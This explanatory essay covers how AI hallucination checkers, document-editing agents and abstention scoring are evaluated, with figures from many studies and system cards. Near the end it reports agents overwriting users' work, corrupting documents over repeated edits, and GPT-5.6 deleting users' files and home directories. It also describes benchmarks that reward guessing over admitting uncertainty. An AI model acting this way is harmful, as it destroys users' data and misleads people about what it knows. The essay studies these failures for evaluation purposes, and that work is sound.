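FaithJudge and HHEM, the two checkers behind Vectara's leaderboards, measure source support. Before building FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM and other checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries, using balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%. The open version of HHEM averaged 65.8% when it labelled whole summaries, and no checker reached 78%. On FaithBench, the hardest set, HHEM scored 52.6%. FaithBench is a slightly unfair test of HHEM, because it consists of articles on which several checkers, including HHEM, had often disagreed.

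FaithBench has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models in which annotators marked the hallucinations. When FaithJudge assesses one summary, its prompt includes the other nine and their annotations. OpenAI's o3-mini scored at most 68.8% on FaithBench without these examples and 84.0% with them. With the examples, its macro-averaged F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the two labels, was 82.1%. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with "unwanted" hallucinations, a sensitivity of 81%, and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 clean ones, a specificity of 87%.

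Those figures leave out 151 summaries that annotators labelled questionable (67) or "benign" (84). A benign summary adds information that general knowledge supports but the article does not contain. FaithJudge flagged only 34 of the benign summaries. Under a strict definition of source support, all 84 are hallucinations, and counting them lowers FaithJudge's sensitivity to 74%. FaithJudge therefore often accepts the kind of true addition that GPT-5.4 penalized.

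FaithJudge also ranks models more accurately than the HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs that ten models make, FaithJudge put six in a different order from a ranking based on all the human annotations, while the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in a different order. But FaithJudge needs human annotations of other responses to the same document, which is practical for a fixed leaderboard but would require a company whose documents change every week to keep paying annotators. Some evaluators use a panel of AI judges instead, including a three-judge panel for legal work. On FaithBench, majority votes of three and four models scored 80.7% and 80.2%, below o3-mini alone.

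### Disagreement between annotators

All these comparisons treat human labels as the truth, which is reasonable when annotators have a verified answer to check against. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked the output of 17 models against verified answers and evidence, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers looked for factual errors in long chatbot replies about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. They often agreed that a section had no errors but seldom agreed that one did. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.15. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections and found errors in most of them. In nearly all of these 834 sections, the annotators had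 disagreed with each other or with a GPT-5 judge. A typical first-pass annotator had found about 20% of the errors identified in the review, while GPT-5 had found 71% of those identified by the experts and 80% of those identified by the fact-checkers.

GPT-5's measured accuracy as a judge depended heavily on which human labels were used. Only 2% of its flags counted as correct on the sections where all the first-pass annotators agreed, compared with 90% against the reviewed labels. The 90% figure is somewhat inflated, because GPT-5's own flags helped decide which sections were reviewed, and the reviewers read its comments. The reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

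Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found something similar in two older sets of news summaries. Two adjudicators re-examined cases where the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the original label, the adjudicators' final decision favoured the models in 71% of cases in one set and 87% in the other. I would discount these numbers a little.

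Two of the paper's authors served as adjudicators, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. Cases they could not settle went to a vote in which each model had one of five votes, so two models and one adjudicator could decide the outcome.

Experts also make mistakes when they check claims. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked long AI-written research reports in their own fields, with some claims with known answers hidden among the rest. The specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims contained a planted error, so the usual mistake was presumably to accept a false claim. Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which the specialists reviewed verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable AI agents.

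Collecting more labels helps with careless mistakes. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) gathered up to six labels per sample when annotators disagreed, then dropped several annotators whom a statistical model rated as poor. Such a model rates annotators largely by how well they agree with one another, so it cannot detect an error that most of them share.

### Correcting a rate for checker error

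If a checker's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra removes their effect on the rate. Let θ be the true share of hallucinated answers. The checker flags some of these, in proportion to its sensitivity, and it also flags a share of the clean answers equal to 1 − specificity:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

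Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges. The correction works only if the denominator is above zero, which means the checker does better than chance.

Suppose a checker with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85 flags 20% of a system's answers. The true hallucination rate is (0.20 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 contain a hallucination, and the checker flags 60 of them. It also flags 140 of the 933 clean answers, so seven in ten flags are false alarms. The checker would flag 15% of answers even if the system never hallucinated. It overstates any true rate below 60% and understates any true rate above 60%.

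The checker's error rates have to come from answers like the ones being measured. FaithJudge flagged 13% of the clean summaries on FaithBench, but only 6.65% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses on its own leaderboard. Putting its FaithBench sensitivity and specificity into the formula gives a true hallucination rate of about −10% for Gemini, which is impossible. FaithJudge must wrongly flag a smaller share of Gemini's clean responses than of the clean summaries on FaithBench, which used deliberately difficult articles.

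### When specificity differs between systems

People often assume that a checker's errors cancel out when they compare two systems. They do if the checker treats both systems alike, at least as far as the ranking goes. In the labelling study, GPT-5-mini with the short support prompt flagged 40% of Gemma's clean answers and 81% of Mistral's. The published counts show what this does to a comparison:

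| | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 38.0% | 51.0% | 13.0 points |
| Judge's raw rate | 60.0% | 89.7% | 29.7 points |
| Corrected with error rates pooled over all three models | 15.4% | 83.7% | 68.3 points |

The judge more than doubled the gap, and the correction more than doubled it again. The correction divides the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is only 0.43 for the pooled figures, so it magnifies any difference that false alarms created. Using each model's own error rates would recover the human figures exactly, because those rates come from the same answers as the human figures.

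Correcting a judge's verdicts with the same error rates for every model can even rank the worse model first. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the share of biology questions that two models answered correctly. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. Correcting each model separately removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was better.

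Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each system, along with the difference between systems and an interval for that difference. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, which can mislead even when the difference is small. On maths questions, the two models were almost level and the interval included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

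### How many human labels to collect

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels, and the corrected rate needs an interval that reflects this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one. If the checker flags a share *p* of *n* answers, and people have labelled a separate sample with *m*₀ clean and *m*₁ hallucinated answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

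[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁] ÷ (sens + spec − 1)²

and the 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this. Their full version adds small adjustments for small samples.

In the example above, with 1,000 checked answers and a labelled sample of 100 clean and 100 hallucinated ones, the corrected rate is 6.7% plus or minus 9.3 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most of the answers are clean. Labelling 180 clean answers and 20 hallucinated ones reduces the margin to 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small labelled pilot sample to choose the split.

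Using the same 200 labels on a random sample of the system's answers, without the checker, would give a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Human labelling alone is therefore better when the hallucination rate is fairly low and the checker is only moderately accurate. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model responses, where none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. The correction helps most when the true rate is near 50% and the checker is very accurate.

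Evaluators can also combine the two. In a method called PPI++, which Fiedler tested, people label a random sample of one system's answers, and the checker labels both that sample and a much larger set:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (checker's rate in the large set − checker's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the checker tracks the human labels. If the checker is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is simply the rate from the human labels. In the running example, the method would reduce the margin from 3.5 points to about 3.1. It did best overall in Fiedler's tests, though on the biology questions it estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points when the real lead was 4.8.

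Evaluators should also allow for errors that come in groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, using 164 human-labelled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates. To calculate uncertainty intervals, it resampled whole papers and redrew the judge's error rates many times, recalculating the result each time. Evaluators estimating claim-level rates would similarly resample whole answers.

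None of these intervals accounts for mistakes in the human labels. If annotators miss real errors, as most did in the medical replies, a checker that catches those errors appears to raise false alarms. Its measured specificity is then too low, and the correction subtracts real hallucinations.

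## Whether edits fix errors without adding new ones

A false alarm from a hallucination checker distorts the measured hallucination rate, which an evaluator can later correct. But if software also edits text based on the checker's verdicts, a false alarm can cause it to delete a correct sentence. Evaluators therefore need to measure edits separately, whether a system is repairing its own answer or changing a document for a user.

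### Five outcomes of an edit

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and an editor (a person or a program) changes 14 claims. Comparing the two versions claim by claim gives five outcomes, illustrated here with the refund reply:

| Outcome | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Error fixed | "Customers can return sale items" becomes "Customers cannot return sale items" | 6 |
| Error replaced by another | It becomes "Customers can return sale items for store credit" | 2 |
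| Error missed | It stays as it was | 2 |
| True claim changed harmlessly | "30 days" becomes "a period of 30 days" | 5 |
| True claim made false | "30 days" becomes "28 days" | 1 |

The editor leaves the other 84 true claims alone. Three measures describe the result:

edit precision = errors fixed ÷ all claims changed

edit recall = errors fixed ÷ all errors in the original

preservation = true claims that are still there and still true ÷ all true claims in the original

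Precision is 6 out of 14, or 43%. Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and preservation is 89 out of 90, or 99%. Five errors remain, including two that the editor missed, two that it replaced with other errors, and one that it introduced into correct text. An editor that fixed five of the ten errors and changed nothing else would also leave five, but its precision would be 100%.

This definition of precision counts harmless rewording as an error. That is sensible for a contract, where somebody has to reread every changed clause, but harsh for a chatbot's reply. Leaving out the five harmless changes would raise precision to 6 out of 9, or 67%, so evaluators need to say which rule they used. They should also count deletions separately from corrections, because deleting a false claim doesn't supply the right information. Deleting a true claim counts as a loss in preservation.

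An editor's value also depends on how many errors the text had to begin with. The editor above fixes 60% of errors but makes one in every 90 true claims false. If those rates held for a text with one error per 100 claims, it would remove 0.6 errors per 100 claims on average and add 1.1. Below about 1.8 errors per 100 claims, it would add more errors than it removed.

Something similar may explain a result in *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026), where a separate component called Jev judged whether an agent's work on a spreadsheet was finished or needed revision. Adding Jev raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered that of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. The other four models tested also did worse with Jev. In one task, Sol correctly left some cells blank, but Jev rejected the output. Sol then filled the cells with "Keep", and the task failed.

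Scoring a revision on both support and preservation goes back to RARR, a 2022 system by Gao and colleagues. RARR searches the web for evidence about a passage and edits the parts that disagree with that evidence. The paper combined scores for attribution, a form of source support, and preservation in a harmonic mean, so that a low score on either would pull down the total. Its preservation score multiplied a judgement of whether the original intent survived by a measure of how few characters had changed. Character count alone is a weak guide to damage, because turning "30 days" into "28 days" changes two characters, while a harmless rewording can change dozens.

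Researchers who study grammar correction also try to limit needless changes. They usually score systems with F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives precision more weight. The editor in the example would score 45%. *RLDE* (2026), a paper on automatic document editing, also reports an unnecessary-edit rate, which was 12.4% for its own system and 22.1% for GPT-4, now an old model. GPT-4 was still rated higher for overall quality, at 4.6 out of 5 against 4.4, so making fewer needless edits did not by itself produce the better text.

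### Three ways to repair an answer

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tested what happens when a RAG system acts on a checker's verdicts. Their experiment at Leiden University used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. It counted unsupported statements as hallucinations, whether or not they were true. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as hallucinated. According to the human labels, 740 of these were hallucinated and 176 were not. The detector also missed 203 hallucinated answers, which therefore never reached the repair stage.

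Software split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims. A verifier, the language model Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim. The 3,014 claims with a probability below 50% went to repair, and each answer went through three versions of it:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Replacement puts in the fragment of the source that overlaps most with the claim, or deletes the claim if that fragment fails a check.
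- Rewriting asks a smaller model to correct the claim. If the new version fails the check, the system tries replacement and then deletion.

The check rejects new text containing any number, date or name that is not in the source, and the verifier must also accept the text. One answer stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the 15 years. Deletion removed both claims, while rewriting produced the ideal correction, "She could face 15 years in prison". But rewriting often failed. Of the 3,014 claims sent to repair, that version of the system rewrote 913, replaced 459 and deleted the other 1,642, or 54%.

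Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination:

| | Untouched | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged hallucinated by Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Judged hallucinated by Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Judged hallucinated by Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Average share of text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

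Deletion left the fewest answers with a judged hallucination and kept the least text, while rewriting left the most such answers and kept the most text. The methods ranked in the same order with all three judges, although with Llama as the judge, the difference between replacement and rewriting could be due to chance.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. Deletion lowered the rate by 39 points according to Qwen and by 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier, so it was partly evaluating its own output. All three judges were poor at recognising clean answers. Before any repair, Qwen flagged 74% of the answers that human annotators had passed, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

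After deletion, Qwen flagged 54% of all answers, a lower rate than on the clean originals. Some of the apparent improvement therefore probably comes from removing text that Qwen had wrongly flagged. Valjakka and colleagues likewise found that a judge raised fewer false alarms after they shortened correct answers.

The verifier's own errors can be measured better because Mulakkayala and colleagues compared its verdicts with the human markings. They could match 6,921 of the claims to a place in the original answer, and 1,206 of these overlapped a marked hallucination. The verifier flagged 2,584 claims. Of these, 1,035 overlapped a marked hallucination and 1,549 did not, so its precision was 0.401 and its recall was 0.858.

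If the human labels are right, these figures limit the repair system's edit precision on these claims to about 40%, however good the rewriting is, because the other 60% of the claims sent to repair had nothing wrong with them. Edit recall cannot exceed 86%. Deletion removed all 1,549 wrongly flagged claims, or 27% of the claims without a marked error. A stricter threshold that sent only claims with a probability below 10% to repair would have spared 451 of these claims but missed 83 more claims with marked errors.

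The same problem shows up in whole answers. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 that annotators had labelled clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, since annotators in other studies often miss errors. Mulakkayala and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish these edits from ones that damaged sound answers.

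They also did not have anyone rate whether the repaired answers were complete, helpful or fluent, and the share of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its confusing menu. The new sentence had source support and counted as kept text, but it did not describe the ambiance. The experiment is good evidence that deletion improves source support but loses content, but it does not show which of the three methods a developer should use.

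### Planting errors to see which ones survive

The Leiden experiment could not show how many errors each method fixed, because people had labelled only the original answers. Evaluators can avoid this problem by planting errors in a sound document. They then know where each error is and what the correct text is.

*PaperAnchor* (2026) planted up to six errors in each of 24 research papers before an AI agent revised the paper in response to a review. When software automatically checked the agent's work at each edit, none of the planted errors survived. When the agent's instructions instead let it choose when to use the same check, the results were no better than with no check. An evaluator who learns that a system has access to a checking tool therefore still needs to find out whether the tool runs.

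A test with planted errors also has to check the rest of the document. *PatchWrite* (2026) planted faults in AI-drafted manuscripts and compared repairing a single line with rewriting a whole section. With both methods, the manuscripts always compiled into a finished paper in typesetting software, but rewriting damaged lines without planted faults. A test that checked only whether the manuscript compiled would have rated the two methods equal.

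### Documents after twenty edits

Most editing requests ask for a change to a sound document rather than a repair, and the user expects the rest of the content to stay intact. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured whether it does with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

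The method depends on edits that can be undone. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it receives those files and instructions to merge them in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so nobody has to write a reference answer for either step. A program compares the content of the merged ledger with the original, and their similarity is the reconstruction score.

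Each field has its own comparison program. For recipes, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, on real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens. They also gave the model other documents on the same topic that it did not need.

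These are the scores of the three best models in the April 2026 paper and one older model. A large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

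The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average across all 19 was 50%. For most models, large losses caused more than 80% of the total damage. The best models therefore did most of their damage in occasional bad round trips rather than gradually. In roughly half of the runs where these three models had a large loss, the first one came after the sixth interaction, so a user who checked only the first few edits could easily have concluded that checking was unnecessary. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it, which is probably harder to notice because nothing is missing.

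Scores also depended on the type and length of the document. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models lost almost nothing, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5% to 77.8%.

In the main experiment, the models had to write out every changed file in full, so Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%.

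### Does a round trip resemble real delegation?

The result with tools drew the most criticism. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that the file tools could only read or write a whole file, so a model using them still had to reproduce the text it wasn't changing. Coding agents usually have a command that replaces one piece of text and leaves the rest alone. The models could have made targeted changes by running code, and GPT 5.4 used code for 45% of its edits. Another commenter, who builds coding tools, doubted that targeted replacement is more accurate than rewriting the file.

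The criticism is fair up to a point, and the experiment shouldn't be used to argue that tools in general make editing worse. But the criticism weakens the main result less, because many office workers do give a chatbot a whole document and get a whole one back, as other commenters noted. A replacement command would also help less with tasks like splitting a ledger, where most of the content has to move.

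The round trip may also be a poor match for real work. People don't normally ask an assistant to split a ledger, merge it again, and keep making such requests for 20 interactions. They would often look at the document between edits and catch some of the damage. Each round trip also contains two edits, and the score doesn't show which one caused the damage. If both did equal damage, GPT 5.4's loss of 5.7 points in the first round trip is about 3 points per edit.

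Other features of the design make the models look better than they are. A model that does only part of the first edit has less to undo, and one that returned every document unchanged would score 100%. Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review 12,409 editing steps to see how common such shortcuts were. Models made at least a partial attempt in 93.8% of the steps, but in 16.7% the attempt was only partial. The scores therefore measure preservation and are weak evidence of how well the models carried out the instructions. The study also did not include people doing the same tasks, so it does not show whether a human assistant would preserve more.

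Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a reply to the discussion, describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success or user outcomes. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the reply gives no figures for such systems, and the case of GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev shows that a verification step can also make results worse.

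### Newer systems and protected content

The 19 models in DELEGATE-52 are now old. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, so current models would probably score higher still. Newer systems have been tested on other tasks, where they still damage content the user wanted to keep.

In *The Last Mile Is the File*, Wu and Wu (2026) tested three AI products on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. Each task lists required changes and protected content, and an output passes only if it makes all the changes and leaves the protected content intact. A system that returns the file unchanged therefore fails, which covers the main gap in DELEGATE-52.

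One of the products was OpenAI's agent Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol. On the 50 easy tasks, it made every required change but passed only 42, because in the other eight it also made a hidden worksheet visible. Whether that matters depends on what is in the worksheet. Codex still averaged 98.4 out of 100 on these tasks under a scheme that gives partial credit and counts protected content for only a few points, so a high average can hide damage to one file in six.

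No product passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which involve a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document. Failure to preserve existing content was only part of the problem, because neither Codex nor Doubao, another of the products, made all the required changes in any of them. The zero pass rate is also a harsh measure, because one failed check fails the whole task, the checks may reject some legitimate alternatives, and no independent reviewers judged the outputs.

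Two errors by the third product, WorkBuddy, show what a comparison of visible text can miss. In one spreadsheet, it reportedly replaced a formula for an average with the formula's current result. The number was correct, but it won't update when the data changes. In a document, it correctly changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the condition that the invoice must be compliant. *DocOps* (2026), another test of AI agents on office documents, calls the first kind of damage "destructive editing" and also found it in headings, bookmarks and rules limiting what users can enter in a cell.

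Damage still builds up over successive edits, too. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and two other models edited audio and video by writing code, with one new request in each of three rounds. By the third round, the models passed 88% to 92% of the checks on source content that they had passed at the start.

### Finishing a task without overwriting the user's work

Agents often work on files that a person is changing at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators deliberately put user changes and data in the agent's way. One score is for not overwriting them, and the other is for completing the task correctly as well. OpenAI published these results for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models:

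| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

If both scores cover the same tasks, Sol left the user's work intact but failed to complete the task correctly in 39% of them. GPT-5.5 did better than Sol on the first score, but the two scored equally on doing the whole job. The evaluators made these conflicts difficult on purpose, so the figures are not estimates of how often the models overwrite files in ordinary use.

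An earlier test, in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, required agents to undo their own changes after a long session while keeping the user's. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work in 57% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 53%. The gap was wider for restoring everything perfectly, which GPT-5.5 did in 52% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 18%.

Such failures have affected users. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 deleted people's files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access to their computers, and in some cases it wiped the entire home directory. OpenAI says its later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as losing data. A model can also take fewer destructive actions by attempting less, so the figure to compare is the share of tasks it completes with the user's work intact.

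## Scoring a system for declining to answer

A chatbot can avoid false statements by answering fewer questions, so a test that counts only errors favours a system that refuses everything. Counting only correct answers favours a system that always guesses, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a refusal. A useful score has to weigh errors against refusals. Except where noted, the tests below count a false answer as a hallucination even if a source supports it.

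### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Kalai and colleagues point out that this grading also rewards systems with a search tool for guessing when the search finds nothing conclusive. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, might give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10, but its instructions allow 5 or 6 for a "fair" answer that contains hallucinations.

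Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave 3.7 times as many wrong answers. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order.

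When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini declined to answer 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about one in ten of its extra answers was right, so most of its original refusals were sensible.

### Stating the price of an error

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

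*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats declining when the expected score for answering, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. This expands to *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

With a target of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and declining have the same average score. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this target as 2, which doesn't match its own formula and would make answering worthwhile from 67%. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

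The 2026 version expresses the same rule as a reward, giving *t* points for declining and none for an error. The best decision stays the same. If declining earns 75% of the credit, answering makes sense only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty to the model, as exams do for students. They chose mainstream benchmarks because developers can more easily ignore a separate hallucination test. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often declines to answer and one that rarely does can each be best under a different penalty, and developers have no agreed way to choose between them.

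To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four models. The model answers a question twice, compares the two answers, and declines if they disagree. These are the average scores per question on SimpleQA, without and with the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
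| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they used the stated penalty. They would also adopt it if the penalty were applied without telling the models, because the safeguard still improved all four models' scores when each error lost a point. Telling the models about the penalty also raised scores without the safeguard, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

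With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored.

### Coverage and error among answered questions

Any single score hides how a system earned it. Two rates give a fuller description:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

selective error = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

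In the first SimpleQA comparison, GPT-5-mini had 37% coverage and 57% selective error, while o4-mini had 97% coverage and 79% selective error. Both rates matter because a system can usually lower its selective error by answering only the easiest questions.

If a system gives each answer a confidence score, a developer can choose how many answers to show. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. The developer ranks the answers by confidence and shows only the top ones:

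| Answers shown | Wrong | Selective error | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 5% | 18 | 16 |
| 40 | 4 | 10% | 32 | 24 |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 36 | 12 |
| 80 | 24 | 30% | 32 | −16 |
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 20 | −60 |

Plotting selective error against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the confidence scores were useless, the curve would be flat at about 40%. If they were perfect, it would stay at zero until coverage reached 60%, then rise. The curve depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so poorly calibrated scores can still produce a good curve.

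The best point on the curve depends on the penalty. Of the answers ranked 41st to 60th, 12 are right and 8 are wrong (60% accuracy). Showing them raises the total score if the target is 50% (a penalty of 1) but lowers it if the target is 75% (a penalty of 3). A system's total is above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers exceeds the target, so GPT-5-mini, at 43%, would score below zero even with a penalty of 1.

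Most published results give only one point on each model's curve. When one model answers more questions than another and also makes more errors, these points do not show which model has the better curve. A fair comparison requires results at the same coverage or a stated penalty for errors.

### Reading AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test with a penalty of 1. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without tools or documents, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model marks each response as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. A partially correct answer is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8. The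 test reports three measures:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is easy to mistake for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort as the best model, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The gap between those two figures means it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers were about 57% (12 ÷ 21) of the questions it didn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. Because the scores are rounded, the exact rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Only about 13% of its fully right or wrong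 answers were wrong.

GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that it did not get right, so about 37% of its responses were wrong, or about 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. The blog Live in the Future made the mistake of dividing 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 wrong answers for every correct one.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest hallucination rate on the December list, at 4%, followed by a small model called LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A rate of 4% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it nearly always declined or gave a partial answer. That is valuable if the model also answers most of the questions it can, but the rate doesn't measure this, so a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B probably gets its low rate by refusing often, since such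 a small model can store relatively few facts.

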